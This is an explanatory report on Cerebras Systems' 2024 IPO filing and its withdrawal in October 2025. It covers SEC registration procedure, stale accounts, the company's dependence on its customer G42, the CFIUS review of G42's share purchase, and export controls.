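# Why Cerebras Withdrew Its IPO Registration in October 2025

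## What had Cerebras filed, and what does withdrawing it mean?

Cerebras Systems, founded in 2016 and based in Sunnyvale, California, designs computer chips for artificial intelligence. On September 30, 2024, it publicly filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. It had not yet gone public when, on October 3, 2025, it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, for permission to withdraw the filing. Three days earlier, it had announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors. It publicly filed again in April 2026 and listed its shares in May.

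Most chipmakers cut a silicon wafer into many small chips, but Cerebras makes a single chip the size of the wafer. The WSE-3, the model on sale at the time of the first filing, has 900,000 computing cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The company said it was 57 times the size of the leading GPU, the kind of processor that Nvidia sells for AI work. Cerebras argued in its *Prospectus Summary* of September 2024 that AI calculations are simple but very numerous, and their results have to move constantly to and from memory. Moving that data across hundreds or thousands of GPUs takes time and electricity, whereas much of it can stay on a single large chip. Cerebras builds the chip into a computer, the CS-3, which powers and cools it, and can link up to 2,048 of these computers into a supercomputer. Customers buy the machines to run on their own premises or pay by use through Cerebras's cloud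 or a partner's. They use them to train AI models or to run trained ones, which the industry calls inference. Revenue was $78.7 million in 2023 and $136.4 million in the first half of 2024 alone, a large part of it from one customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42.

### The path to a US listing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register the sale with the SEC. For an IPO, it normally files a registration statement on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. The SEC's staff check whether the disclosure meets the rules, but they do not rate the shares. The cover of Cerebras's drafts carried the usual notice that the SEC had neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

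A company planning an IPO usually starts by confidentially sending the SEC a draft registration statement, which it revises in response to comments from SEC staff. In 2012, under the JOBS Act, the SEC began accepting confidential drafts from "emerging growth companies", which have revenue below a set ceiling and which Congress had excused from some disclosure duties. In 2017 it opened the process to every company planning an IPO, according to the law firm's post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025). Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), a company must publish its registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where executives and bankers present the company to investors.

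The company then files public amendments, one of which gives the number of shares on offer and a price range. After that amendment, investors can start placing orders with the underwriters, the banks that buy the new shares and resell them. Once there are enough orders, the company asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective and agrees on a final price with the banks. Nobody may sell a share until the statement is effective, and the banks don't commit to buying any until then either. Cerebras and its underwriters planned to date their agreement the same day as the final prospectus.

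By law, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing unless the company delays it. Companies therefore put a standard sentence on the cover that postpones the effective date until they are ready. Cerebras included this sentence from its first draft onward, which is how its filing could remain pending for a year.

### How far the first attempt got

Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), the first confidential draft, is dated June 17, 2024. It omitted financial statements for the first quarter of 2024, which the law allows when a company expects newer ones to replace them by the time of the offering. Cerebras committed to adding any financial statements then required before giving investors a prospectus.

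Cerebras publicly disclosed the draft six weeks later, in a short notice on July 31, 2024, and said it had not yet determined the size and price of the offering. The draft is dated June, though some press accounts, including SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2024), say Cerebras submitted it in July.

By August 29, 2024, Cerebras had reached its third draft, which included a ticker symbol, CBRS, where the first had a blank. The company had also strengthened a central claim. In June it wrote that it expected its inference to run 10 times faster than GPU-based services, but by August it wrote that it delivered more than 10 times the speed of such services from the top cloud providers, as benchmarked on leading open-source models.

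The public S-1 followed on September 30, so under the 15-day rule a road show could have begun in mid-October. The lock-up terms in the filing's *Underwriting* section suggest that Cerebras and its banks planned on roughly that timetable. In an IPO, existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. Cerebras' terms would have freed some of their shares early if the stock traded more than 25% above the offering price shortly after the company announced its results for the quarter ending September 30, 2024. The number of shares freed depended on what each holder owned on November 15, 2024. These terms make sense only if Cerebras expected to be trading before the end of that year.

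When Cerebras made its S-1 public, it said it had not determined the number of shares or the price range. The $800 million that later appeared in headlines is an outside estimate from *AI excitement in the IPO market continues* (2024), by the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg had reported a target of $750 million to $1 billion, at a valuation of up to $8 billion, the week before the filing. A year later, Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) reported that the company had not updated its prospectus since September 2024. Cerebras therefore withdrew a first public filing that lacked the terms of the sale, and it had no order book or agreed price to cancel.

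### How a filing goes out of date

The newest accounts in Cerebras's public S-1 ran to June 30, 2024. Under the staff guidance in the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the latest balance sheet in an IPO filing may be no more than 134 days old when the registration statement takes effect. The 134th day after June 30 was November 11, a federal holiday, so the limit moved to the next business day, November 12, 2024. After that, the SEC could not have declared the filing effective without newer figures.

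Third-quarter accounts would have kept the filing current until February 14, 2025, because SEC staff accept them through the 45th day after the financial year ends. After that, Cerebras would have needed audited accounts for all of 2024, which would have been recent enough until mid-May. First-quarter figures would then have been enough until August 12. To sell shares in early October 2025, the company would have needed audited results for 2024 and interim results for the first half of 2025, but the balance sheet on file was 460 days old.

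Accountants call such figures "stale", and a company cannot avoid replacing them by amending only the text. The age limits apply each time the company files a version of the registration statement and again on the day it takes effect, according to Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented*. The SEC's staff may also decline to start reviewing a filing whose accounts are too old, with limited exceptions, mostly for drafts. New accounts require changes to much of the prospectus. The table of contents of Cerebras's first draft lists sections on capitalization, dilution and management's discussion of results, which all depend on the financial statements. The descriptions of the business, its customers and its risks also need updating, since investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a registration statement.

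Cerebras could have done this work, though extensive, by amending its existing S-1 instead of withdrawing it. Stale accounts prevent a registration statement from taking effect but don't cancel it. Under the SEC procedures of 2017, a company with a public filing in progress could even submit later amendments for confidential review, provided it published them before the offering.

### What happens on withdrawal

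Companies withdraw a registration under Rule 477 of the Securities Act rules by sending the SEC a request, which appears in its database as Form RW. The request must be signed, state the grounds in full and confirm that the company sold no securities in the offering. The procedure is common. The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that about 548 companies use it each year.

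Until 2001, the SEC had to consent to every withdrawal, after finding it consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors. The SEC's *Integration of Abandoned Offerings* (2001) explains the amendments that changed this. A request to withdraw an entire registration statement that has not yet taken effect is now granted on filing, unless the SEC objects within 15 calendar days. The agency wanted companies with stalled public offerings to be able to turn quickly to private investors. Cerebras, however, closed its private round before withdrawing.

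Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reported that Cerebras filed its request late on Friday, October 3, 2025, saying it did not plan to go ahead with the offering described in the S-1. The trade publication Verdict added that the company asked the SEC to issue a formal order confirming the withdrawal, return or destroy supplementary material it had given the staff, and credit its fees. Under the 2001 rule, the withdrawal did not depend on that order. The SEC had until October 18 to object.

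The S-1 and the withdrawal request both stay in the SEC's online database, so anyone can still read the 2024 prospectus and compare it with its successor. The SEC can also still act against a company over the contents of a withdrawn filing. By contrast, a company that abandons its offering while its drafts are still confidential does not have to publish them.

Rule 457(p) provides the fee credit. A company pays the SEC a registration fee based on the value of the securities it registers. If it withdraws, it can apply the fee for the unsold securities to a later registration statement, provided it files that statement within five years of first filing the earlier one. For Cerebras, that period runs to September 30, 2029. The fees are small compared with a large IPO. The SEC put the average at $22,962 for the 851 registration statements that companies withdrew from 1995 to 1999. Because requesting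 the credit takes little effort, a request is weak evidence that a company has firm plans to return.

### Filing again

Withdrawal does not bar a later IPO. The fee credit is for companies that file again. SEC staff have also confirmed, in an answer that PwC reproduces, that a company filing for an IPO may reuse exhibits from a registration statement it withdrew. But it cannot revive the old filing, so it needs a new registration statement, current accounts and a fresh review.

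That review can again begin in private. On March 3, 2025, seven months before Cerebras withdrew, the SEC's staff widened the confidential process. The largest change let companies that were already public submit confidential drafts no matter how long they had been reporting to the SEC, where previously they could do so only within a year of their IPO (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements*). The staff also accepted more types of form and let companies omit certain underwriter details from a first draft so that the review could start sooner, according to the announcement reprinted in *Corp Fin Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025).

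The only new option Cerebras gained in March 2025 was to start a confidential filing before it had chosen its banks. The older rules already entitled it to a second confidential filing, because it had never sold shares to the public and so still counted as a pre-IPO company.

According to Renaissance Capital, Cerebras sent the SEC a new confidential draft on December 22, 2025, eleven weeks after the withdrawal. Outsiders learned of it only in March 2026, when people familiar with the matter described an offering that could raise about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). Cerebras filed its second public S-1 on April 17, again without a price range. On May 11 it filed Form 8-A, the short form that registers a company's shares for trading on an exchange.

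| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17, 2024 | First confidential draft of the S-1 |
| July 31, 2024 | Cerebras announces the confidential submission |
| September 30, 2024 | First public S-1 |
| November 12, 2024 | Last day on which that S-1 could take effect with its June 30 accounts |
| October 3, 2025 | Withdrawal request |
| December 22, 2025 | New confidential draft |
| April 17, 2026 | Second public S-1 |
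| May 11, 2026 | Form 8-A for the exchange listing |

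## Why did the first prospectus worry investors?

The September 2024 prospectus described a company growing very fast, mainly because one customer had started buying. Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026) named three things that had bothered prospective investors in 2024: customer concentration, the ties to G42, and an old guilty plea by the chief executive, Andrew Feldman. Without an order book, nobody can measure how much these concerns would have reduced demand for the shares, but commentators raised them at the time. About a week before it expected the road show to start, the financial data company Daloopa published a note that called the concentration alarming and flagged Feldman's past.

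### How much of the revenue came from G42

Cerebras's revenue more than tripled in 2023, and in the first half of 2024 it was almost 16 times as much as a year earlier, but most of it came from one customer, G42. In *Risk Factors*, Cerebras disclosed that G42 accounted for 83% of revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. Cerebras had no revenue from G42 in 2022, according to its August 2024 draft.

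| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | First half 2023 | First half 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 24.6 | 78.7 | 8.7 | 136.4 |
| From G42 | 0 | 65.1 | 3.7 | 119.1 |
| From everyone else | 24.6 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 17.3 |
| Everyone else: hardware | 15.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Everyone else: services | 9.0 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 14.3 |
| Net loss | 177.7 | 127.2 | 77.8 | 66.6 |

(Rounding leaves a small gap in the 2023 column.)

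Cerebras's revenue rose by $54.1 million in 2023 only because sales to G42 grew. Sales to other customers fell by $11 million, or about 45%. G42 also accounted for about 90% of the increase in revenue from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2024.

Sales to customers other than G42 recovered in 2024 to three and a half times their level in the first half of 2023. Almost all of that recovery was in services, which include technical support, cloud computing and building AI models to order. Some of this was project work that might not recur, and Cerebras's total services revenue fell from $17.2 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $14.9 million in the second as such work declined. These customers together bought only $3.0 million of hardware in six months, which I think was the weakest figure in the filing for a company asking investors to value it as a rival to Nvidia.

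Cerebras's losses were shrinking but large, totaling $728.2 million from its founding to June 2024. *Quick S-1 Teardown*, an analysis on the venture investor Matt Turck's site, described the growth as incredibly rapid but inefficient, with an operating margin of −136.3% in 2023, excluding share-based pay. On the same measure, the margin for the first half of 2024 works out at about −7%. Research spending barely changed while gross profit rose by $51.6 million. But this improvement also depended on G42. The $17.3 million of revenue from other customers would have covered less than a fifth of the half-year's $97.8 million in operating expenses.

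### The $1.43 billion commitment

Cerebras expected G42 to buy much more. *Dilution* and the discussion of results that follows it describe two agreements from the spring of 2024. In April, G42 said it intended to order at least $300 million of computing products and services, and in May it paid the full $300 million in advance so that Cerebras could pay its suppliers. Also in May, G42 committed to buying about $1.43 billion of systems, installation and support, either itself or through a third party. It had to sign binding purchase orders for the full amount and prepay it by February 28, 2025. Cerebras in turn made pricing commitments to G42 through the end of 2025.

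The commitment was worth about 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue, but most of it was not yet a firm order when the company filed. G42's July order for $178.7 million counted toward the total. In September, MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy another $350 million and paid in advance. That left about $900 million for G42 or its partners to order and prepay within five months. Even after prepayment, Cerebras could book hardware revenue only once it had handed over the machines, usually on shipment or delivery.

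MBZUAI's purchase under G42's agreement added a second large buyer but did not increase the total, because it reduced what G42 had to buy directly. G42 had also told Cerebras that any third party buying under the agreement would pay G42 or its affiliates to run the machines, in buildings they leased. An order from the same city, for machines G42 would operate, would have done little to reassure an investor worried about G42.

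G42's $300 million in advance payments made up nearly all of the $311.8 million in cash that Cerebras's operations brought in during the first half of 2024. In the same months of 2023, operations had used $70.2 million. Cerebras could not spend the G42 money freely, and at the end of June it held $263.0 million in restricted cash, mainly because of these prepayments. If G42 did not place the orders it had planned in April, it could demand back whatever Cerebras had not yet paid to suppliers, and it would take over the rights to the inventory bought with the rest. These terms protected Cerebras from being stuck with parts it had bought for G42, but it could still lose the sale.

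G42 could leave at least one service contract more easily. Cerebras' *Statement of Work* (2024) covers running computer clusters for G42, which could pay the fees from its $300 million advance. G42 could also end the contract early without paying compensation, provided it gave notice and paid the fees due during the notice period. Cerebras blacked out the length of that period and the fees in the public version, so investors could not tell how much revenue was at stake.

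### Discounts and gross margin

Cerebras gave G42 volume discounts, which lowered Cerebras's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sold. The margin fell from 52.8% in the second quarter of 2023 to 31.3% in the third, when Cerebras began to record significant revenue from G42. It had risen to 44.3% by the second quarter of 2024.

Cerebras changed its explanation of the decline in its margin between drafts. The margin fell from 50.5% in the first half of 2023 to 41.1% in the first half of 2024. In the August draft, Cerebras attributed this mainly to a volume discount for "a significant customer order". In the public version a month later, it first cited the much larger share of sales coming from hardware, which usually earns a lower margin than services. It then named G42 as the customer that had received a larger discount in exchange for a high-volume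 order at a fixed price.

The accounts fit the later explanation better. Hardware went from 18% of revenue to 76%, which would have pulled down the overall margin even without a discount. The margin on hardware alone improved. In the first half of 2023, Cerebras sold its hardware for less than it cost, though sales were tiny. The quarterly figures imply that the hardware margin rose from about 18% at the end of 2023 to 40% by the second quarter of 2024, while G42 was buying nearly all the machines. Cerebras credited cheaper components for most of the recovery in its overall margin. But without the undiscounted price, outsiders cannot work out how much profit the company gave up to win the order.

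Fixed prices also meant that Cerebras would bear any increase in its costs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made all of its wafers. Cerebras warned in *Risk Factors* that TSMC had made no formal long-term supply commitment and could raise prices or cut deliveries at short notice. Some customer contracts also entitled the buyer to remedies if Cerebras delivered late.

### A customer that was also an investor

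G42 had owned shares in Cerebras since November 2021, when it paid about $40 million for roughly 1% of the company. In May 2024, the month of the $1.43 billion commitment, it agreed to buy another $335 million of shares.

A sale to an unconnected customer is some evidence of a product's market value. A customer that also owns shares in the supplier has other reasons to buy, since its orders can raise the value of its stake. It might also accept a worse price for the machines in return for a better price for the shares, or the reverse. G42 agreed to both deals in the same month, so neither price alone reliably shows how much it valued the machines or the shares.

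In 2023 G42 spent $65.1 million on Cerebras's products, more than it had paid for its entire stake in the company, so a wish to raise the value of those shares cannot plausibly explain the purchases. That motive would have been stronger if G42 had already held the much larger stake it planned to acquire.

One clause tied further orders to shares. Under the "G42 Option", described in *Dilution*, G42 could buy more shares at a 17.5% discount if it, or certain third parties it directed, placed a single order of more than $500 million. The $1.43 billion already promised did not count toward the $500 million, and total purchases had to stay below $5 billion. The option expired if G42 did not reach the threshold by the end of 2025. G42 could spend up to 10% of the order's value on the discounted shares. For example, a $600 million order would have let it buy shares worth about $73 million for $60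 million, a gain equal to about 2% of the order.

As Daloopa pointed out, this option gave G42 an incentive to keep buying Cerebras's chips, but a benefit of 2% is too small to make an unwanted supercomputer worth buying. The option is better understood as a modest extra discount, which would have come out of the other shareholders' stakes in the company.

The planned share sale also inflated the reported losses. Cerebras had promised to sell shares to G42 and an existing shareholder at a fixed price, and accounting rules required it to record this promise as a forward contract liability, which grows as the shares rise in value. The increase added $30.3 million to the net loss for the first half of 2024, nearly half of the total, although it used no cash and was unrelated to product sales.

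### The case for relying on a large early buyer

Cerebras was open about its dependence on G42 and had a reasonable case for accepting it. A company that builds unusual and expensive computers needs someone to pay for large-scale production before many customers have tried them. In July 2023, Cerebras and G42 announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine linked supercomputers for training AI models. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* described G42 as the deep pockets that Cerebras needed to put its technology into production at this scale. The first order for a cluster that G42 would own, containing 64 Cerebras computers, came in the third quarter of 2023. G42's advance payments then reduced how much of its own money Cerebras had to tie up in parts and unfinished machines. The rising hardware margin is consistent with the argument that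 scale would lower costs.

G42's prepayments may also help explain why sales to others fell in 2023. They gave G42 access to a large part of Cerebras's initial output, which could have left fewer machines for everyone else. Some customers may also have been waiting for the CS-3, which came out in March 2024. Cerebras warned that new models could lead customers to delay purchases, but it did not attribute the decline to either cause, and weak demand would have produced the same figures.

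G42's existing orders were less vulnerable to export controls than one might expect for a customer in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras' *Purchase Order* (2023) names a Delaware subsidiary of G42 as the buyer. Every system that G42 had bought or ordered by September 2024 was in the United States or due to go there, so Cerebras did not need an export license to deliver it. But Cerebras still depended on G42's budget, and it acknowledged that relations between the United States and the Middle East could affect its business.

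There is also evidence that G42 used the computers. According to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*, it trained Jais, its Arabic language model, on Condor Galaxy and used the network for parts of a newer model, K2 Think. G42 also offered computing time on the network to others. Cerebras counted as customers only the parties it invoiced directly, so it would have recorded revenue from anyone who rented its machines through G42 as G42 revenue. More organizations could therefore have used the technology than the sales figures suggest, though the money from those renters still reached Cerebras through one buyer.

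Feldman later conceded to Semafor that G42's share of revenue was "a lot", but argued that the AI industry suits large buyers and that Cerebras would find others. The market was big enough for that by the company's own estimate in *Business*, which put it at $131 billion in 2024 and $453 billion by 2027. But investors in September 2024 had to trust that the other large buyers would come.

### Feldman's guilty plea and the company's controls

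Feldman had pleaded guilty in the 2000s, before Cerebras existed, in a case about accounting controls at an earlier employer. Fortune describes the offense as accounting fraud. Investors deciding whether to trust a company's first public accounts care about its chief executive's history with accounting.

Investors had a more current reason for caution in the prospectus summary, where Cerebras disclosed material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting. These are flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Cerebras warned that if it failed to fix them, it might be unable to report its results accurately or on time. As an emerging growth company, it also planned to use an exemption from having its auditor separately assess those controls.

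## How did the national security review delay the offering, and was it over by October 2025?

The immediate obstacle to a listing in October 2024 was a federal review, although customer concentration and Feldman's record might have lowered the price investors would pay. Cerebras had agreed to sell G42 a much larger stake, and the government was still examining that sale for national security risks when the S-1 became public. The review ended in March 2025, six months before Cerebras withdrew its filing, but G42 never bought the shares.

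### What CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury Department, that examines foreign investments in American companies. Its authority comes from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It can clear a deal, with or without conditions, or send it to the president, who can block it.

CFIUS can review a deal that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. Its rules define control broadly, as the power to decide important matters through votes, board seats, contracts or other means. This review power does not cover a purely passive investor that ends up with 10% or less of the votes. A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review smaller foreign stakes in certain sensitive businesses, including makers of "critical technologies", but only if the stake gives the investor access to non-public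 technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or some other say in decisions about the technology.

A foreign investor can avoid CFIUS jurisdiction by holding non-voting shares, but only if it also has no board rights, no access to nonpublic technical information and no contractual influence over the company.

Many deals do not require a filing with CFIUS, but companies often file anyway because clearance protects them. CFIUS can reopen a case it has formally concluded only in narrow circumstances, such as when the companies gave it false information. If nobody files, CFIUS can still open a review, even after the sale is complete.

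### What G42 had agreed to buy

G42's purchase was part of a funding round that Cerebras began in May 2024. G42 agreed to pay $335 million for 22,851,296 shares, or $14.66 each, by April 15, 2025. The terms appear in Cerebras' *Amended and Restated Series F-1 and F-2 Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), dated September 27, three days before Cerebras publicly filed its S-1.

G42 was to pay $14.66 a share, about 47% less than the fair market value of $27.7448, which the agreement based on the last sale mainly to new investors. The other investors in the round, including the chipmaker AMD, Qualcomm's venture arm and several investment funds, paid the same price, so the discount was not a special favor to a customer. According to Cerebras's final prospectus (2026), they had bought all their shares, for $85 million, by the end of September 2024, and only G42's part of the round was still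 open.

Press reports put G42's planned stake at "more than 5%", but the share counts in the purchase agreement imply about 15% of the company, if all preferred stock is treated as converted and employee options are excluded. Under the original May 2024 terms, these shares carried voting rights. A 15% stake would have put G42 well above the 10% limit for passive investors.

G42's stake could also have grown with its orders. An option allowed G42 to buy discounted shares after placing large new orders, up to about $500 million in total, which was more than its original purchase. The agreement also made these purchases subject to CFIUS approval, wherever it applied.

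### The switch to non-voting shares

Cerebras and G42 filed a joint voluntary notice with CFIUS on August 2, 2024, and received a case number six days later. (Cerebras dates the notice to July in its 2026 prospectus, perhaps because companies usually send CFIUS a draft first.) On September 11, they asked to withdraw the notice. They argued that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over the sale because G42 would now buy non-voting shares. Sixteen days later, they signed the contract that made this change.

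The change to non-voting shares reduced G42's influence less than the term suggests. G42 promised not to convert its shares into voting ones before July 31, 2025, which implies that it might have done so afterward. Under CFIUS's rules, officials assessing convertible shares consider how soon the holder could convert them and whether the holder controls that decision. If Cerebras was still private when the sale closed, it also had to give G42 the rights of a "Major Investor", which in private companies usually include regular financial information. The change also did not affect G42's position as the buyer of most of Cerebras's output.

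The companies agreed that if CFIUS refused the withdrawal, they would need its formal approval before completing the sale, but neither would have to accept certain "burdensome" conditions to get it. Cerebras redacted all six conditions on the list. If CFIUS or the president blocked the sale, the companies would try to agree on a substitute that gave G42 the same financial result without the shares. That promise also lasted only until April 15, 2025.

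Companies need CFIUS's permission to withdraw a notice, and in this case CFIUS took more than six months to grant it.

### Why the offering waited

Cerebras and its banks chose to wait for the CFIUS review before going public, although neither the purchase agreement nor SEC rules required them to. The agreement provided for Cerebras to list first, in which case G42 would have received non-voting common shares instead of preferred ones.

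*Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (Reuters, via CP24, 2025) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that going public without clarity on G42's investment was risky. Buyers of the new shares would not have known whether $335 million in cash would arrive, whether Cerebras would issue another 22.9 million shares at $14.66, or whether the government would impose conditions on dealings with the customer that supplied 87% of revenue. An unfavorable outcome could have hurt the share price soon after trading began.

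On October 8, 2024, Wang, Cherney and Hu reported for Reuters that Cerebras would probably call off the road show scheduled for early the following week. Their sources said the company still expected approval that year and would go ahead with the listing once it had that approval. Cerebras could use the financial statements in its S-1 for an offering only until November 12, so even a five-week delay would require new ones.

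CFIUS did not approve the deal in 2024, though CP24 reported that approval had seemed close late in the year. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025, Cerebras executives hoped that the new administration would readily approve it, but they had to wait for the administration to fill vacant posts, including that of the assistant Treasury secretary who oversees CFIUS. Existing staff had the legal authority to approve the deal, but several CFIUS lawyers told Reuters that G42's past ties to the Chinese company Huawei made approval politically risky. National security lawyers also said that mass dismissals of federal workers had made staff more cautious. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official under President Biden, said that staff would naturally want to brief the incoming policymakers and get their agreement before acting on a high-profile case.

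SiliconANGLE (2025) objected to blaming the Trump administration, arguing that G42's involvement would have caused trouble under any president. The dates largely support that view. CFIUS took 197 days to grant the withdrawal request, and 131 of those days came before the inauguration, so the vacancies can explain at most the last third of the wait.

The case was unusually long. By law, a CFIUS review lasts up to 45 days and any investigation that follows lasts up to another 45, with a possible 15-day extension and then 15 days for the president to decide. If the review began when the case received its number, all of these periods together would have ended in early December 2024. Companies often get more time by withdrawing a notice and refiling it, but Cerebras mentions only one withdrawal in its 2026 prospectus, which CFIUS granted in March 2025.

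### The concern about China

Officials and lawmakers in Washington worried mainly about where American technology might go after it reached Abu Dhabi. Wang and colleagues described a fear that companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and elsewhere in the Middle East were becoming a channel for China to get advanced AI technology that it could not buy directly from the United States. G42 attracted particular attention because it had worked closely with Huawei and invested in Chinese companies.

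G42 responded by cutting those ties. CP24 reported that G42 had to drop Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States in 2024 to clear the way for a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. According to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, G42 also agreed to sell all its Chinese investments. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies". G42 declined to discuss the Cerebras review with Reuters, but said its progress in the United States and Europe reflected growing confidence in the company.

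These steps evidently did not settle the matter, since EnterpriseAM reported that CFIUS was still weighing the Huawei connection after G42 had signed the agreement. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to this concern. Non-voting shares would have done little to address it, because a shareholder needs access to machines, designs or engineers to pass technology to a third country, not votes. G42 already had access to the machines as a customer.

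### Export licenses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls where those machines may be exported, under rules separate from CFIUS's. In October 2023 BIS updated its licensing requirements for certain advanced semiconductors, including components of Cerebras's products. As Cerebras explained in *Risk Factors*, the rules require a license to export these items to several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE. They also require a license to sell them to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

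Cerebras had obtained a license to export its CS-2 computers to G42 in the UAE, though G42's US-based machines had not required one. The license was of limited use for future sales because Cerebras had stopped selling the CS-2 after launching the CS-3, and the company mentioned no license for the CS-3 in the same passage. It warned that BIS might refuse future licenses, act slowly or attach conditions that Cerebras or its customers could not accept.

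CFIUS's review of G42's share purchase was separate from export licensing, and approval in one process would not have settled the other. But the two overlap because CFIUS's power over smaller stakes depends partly on whether a business makes critical technologies, which the government defines largely by its export-control lists. Cerebras's need for export licenses therefore probably weakened its argument that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over G42's stake.

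### What "clearance" meant in March 2025

On March 31, 2025, six days after Reuters reported the further delay, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO* described this as clearance to sell shares to G42. On LinkedIn, Feldman thanked President Trump for making America the best place to invest in AI, and the leaders of G42 and the UAE for their support.

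CFIUS had only granted the request to withdraw the notice, on March 27, according to the notes to the accounts in the 2026 prospectus. The purchase agreement defined "CFIUS Approval" as a finding that no national security concerns remained, a ruling that the sale was outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, or a presidential decision (or failure to act) that let the sale proceed. Cerebras reports none of these. But the agreement did not require any of them if CFIUS granted the withdrawal, so CFIUS no longer blocked the sale. The companies lacked the protection against a later review that a formal approval would have given them.

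The argument about non-voting shares was not enough to secure even the withdrawal. Cerebras says CFIUS granted it on the basis of two changes that Cerebras and G42 had agreed to in principle after discussions with CFIUS. They would remove G42 from the existing share agreement and write a new one, for non-voting preferred stock, if the purchase went ahead. They would also remove the pricing and volume commitments from their May 2024 commercial agreement.

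Because the second change was unrelated to shareholder votes, it suggests that CFIUS was concerned about the whole relationship, in which one foreign company would have held a large stake and a long-term claim on Cerebras's production at agreed prices. The change was also expensive for Cerebras, because the volume commitment was the $1.43 billion of purchases that had supported much of the case for growth in the 2024 prospectus.

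### What happened to the shares

G42 had not bought the shares by the April 15 deadline, 19 days after CFIUS granted the withdrawal. EnterpriseAM had reported after the announcement that the investment was "finally going through". Under the purchase agreement, either side could end the obligation without the other's consent once the deadline passed, but G42 could do so only if it had not caused the delay by breaking the contract.

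Cerebras and G42 never signed the new share agreement. Instead, Cerebras restated the old one in August 2025, according to its 2026 prospectus, to remove G42 and end G42's option to buy more shares. The prospectus lists the round as a sale of 5,798,089 shares for about $85 million, which excludes the 22.9 million shares once meant for G42. The companies also terminated their entire May 2024 commercial agreement, after earlier planning to remove only its pricing and volume commitments.

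Cerebras says no new agreement followed because the two companies missed the deadline, but it does not say why they let it pass. G42 had a strong financial reason to buy, as the shares were already worth more than twice the agreed price and kept rising in value.

| Price used | Per share | Value of G42's 22,851,296 shares |
|---|---|---|
| G42's agreed price | $14.66 | $335 million |
| Fair value at the end of 2024 | $30.56 | $698 million |
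| Private funding round, September 2025 | $36.23 | $828 million |
| IPO price, May 2026 | $185.00 | $4.2 billion |

Cerebras had the opposite incentive, because once the deadline passed it could offer new shares to other investors at a much higher price, and by September it was doing so. That makes it more likely that Cerebras was content to let the deal lapse than that G42 lost interest. But G42 may have had political reasons to step back, or under three weeks may have been too little time to write a new contract.

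G42 later acquired about 8% as many shares as the abandoned purchase would have given it. In December 2025, after the withdrawal, Cerebras issued G42 a warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price) for 1,857,516 non-voting shares at one cent each. G42 exercised it in full in January 2026. Cerebras valued the warrant at $152.4 million and treats that sum as a reduction in revenue over time, much like a discount to a customer.

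### The six months before the withdrawal

Cerebras asked to withdraw its S-1 on October 3, 2025, 190 days after CFIUS released the case. By then, G42's share purchase also no longer existed. An open CFIUS review of that purchase therefore cannot have been the reason for the withdrawal.

Some later coverage is unclear on this point. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) stated that Cerebras pulled its prospectus "amid scrutiny from US regulators", without naming the regulators. If it meant CFIUS, the claim doesn't fit the dates. In December 2025, Reuters more carefully linked the review to the earlier postponement and noted that Cerebras had since announced clearance.

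The review could still have contributed indirectly to the withdrawal. It prevented Cerebras from holding its planned road show in October 2024, and the accounts in the S-1 then went out of date. After the changes that followed the review, the public filing still described a share sale, an option and a $1.43 billion purchase commitment that had all ended. The clearance also did not remove every political risk in dealing with G42. BIS could still refuse an export license, and a new purchase of shares could have led to a new CFIUS case.

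But the review cannot explain why Cerebras stayed private between April and September 2025. Days before the clearance, three people familiar with the executives' thinking told Reuters that the executives intended to proceed with the IPO once they had approval. Other AI companies were able to list. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had gone public the week before Cerebras announced its clearance, though CoreWeave's shares fell 7% on the day of the announcement. For six months after the clearance, Cerebras neither updated its prospectus nor set a date for the IPO.

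## What had changed in the business and its funding by September 2025?

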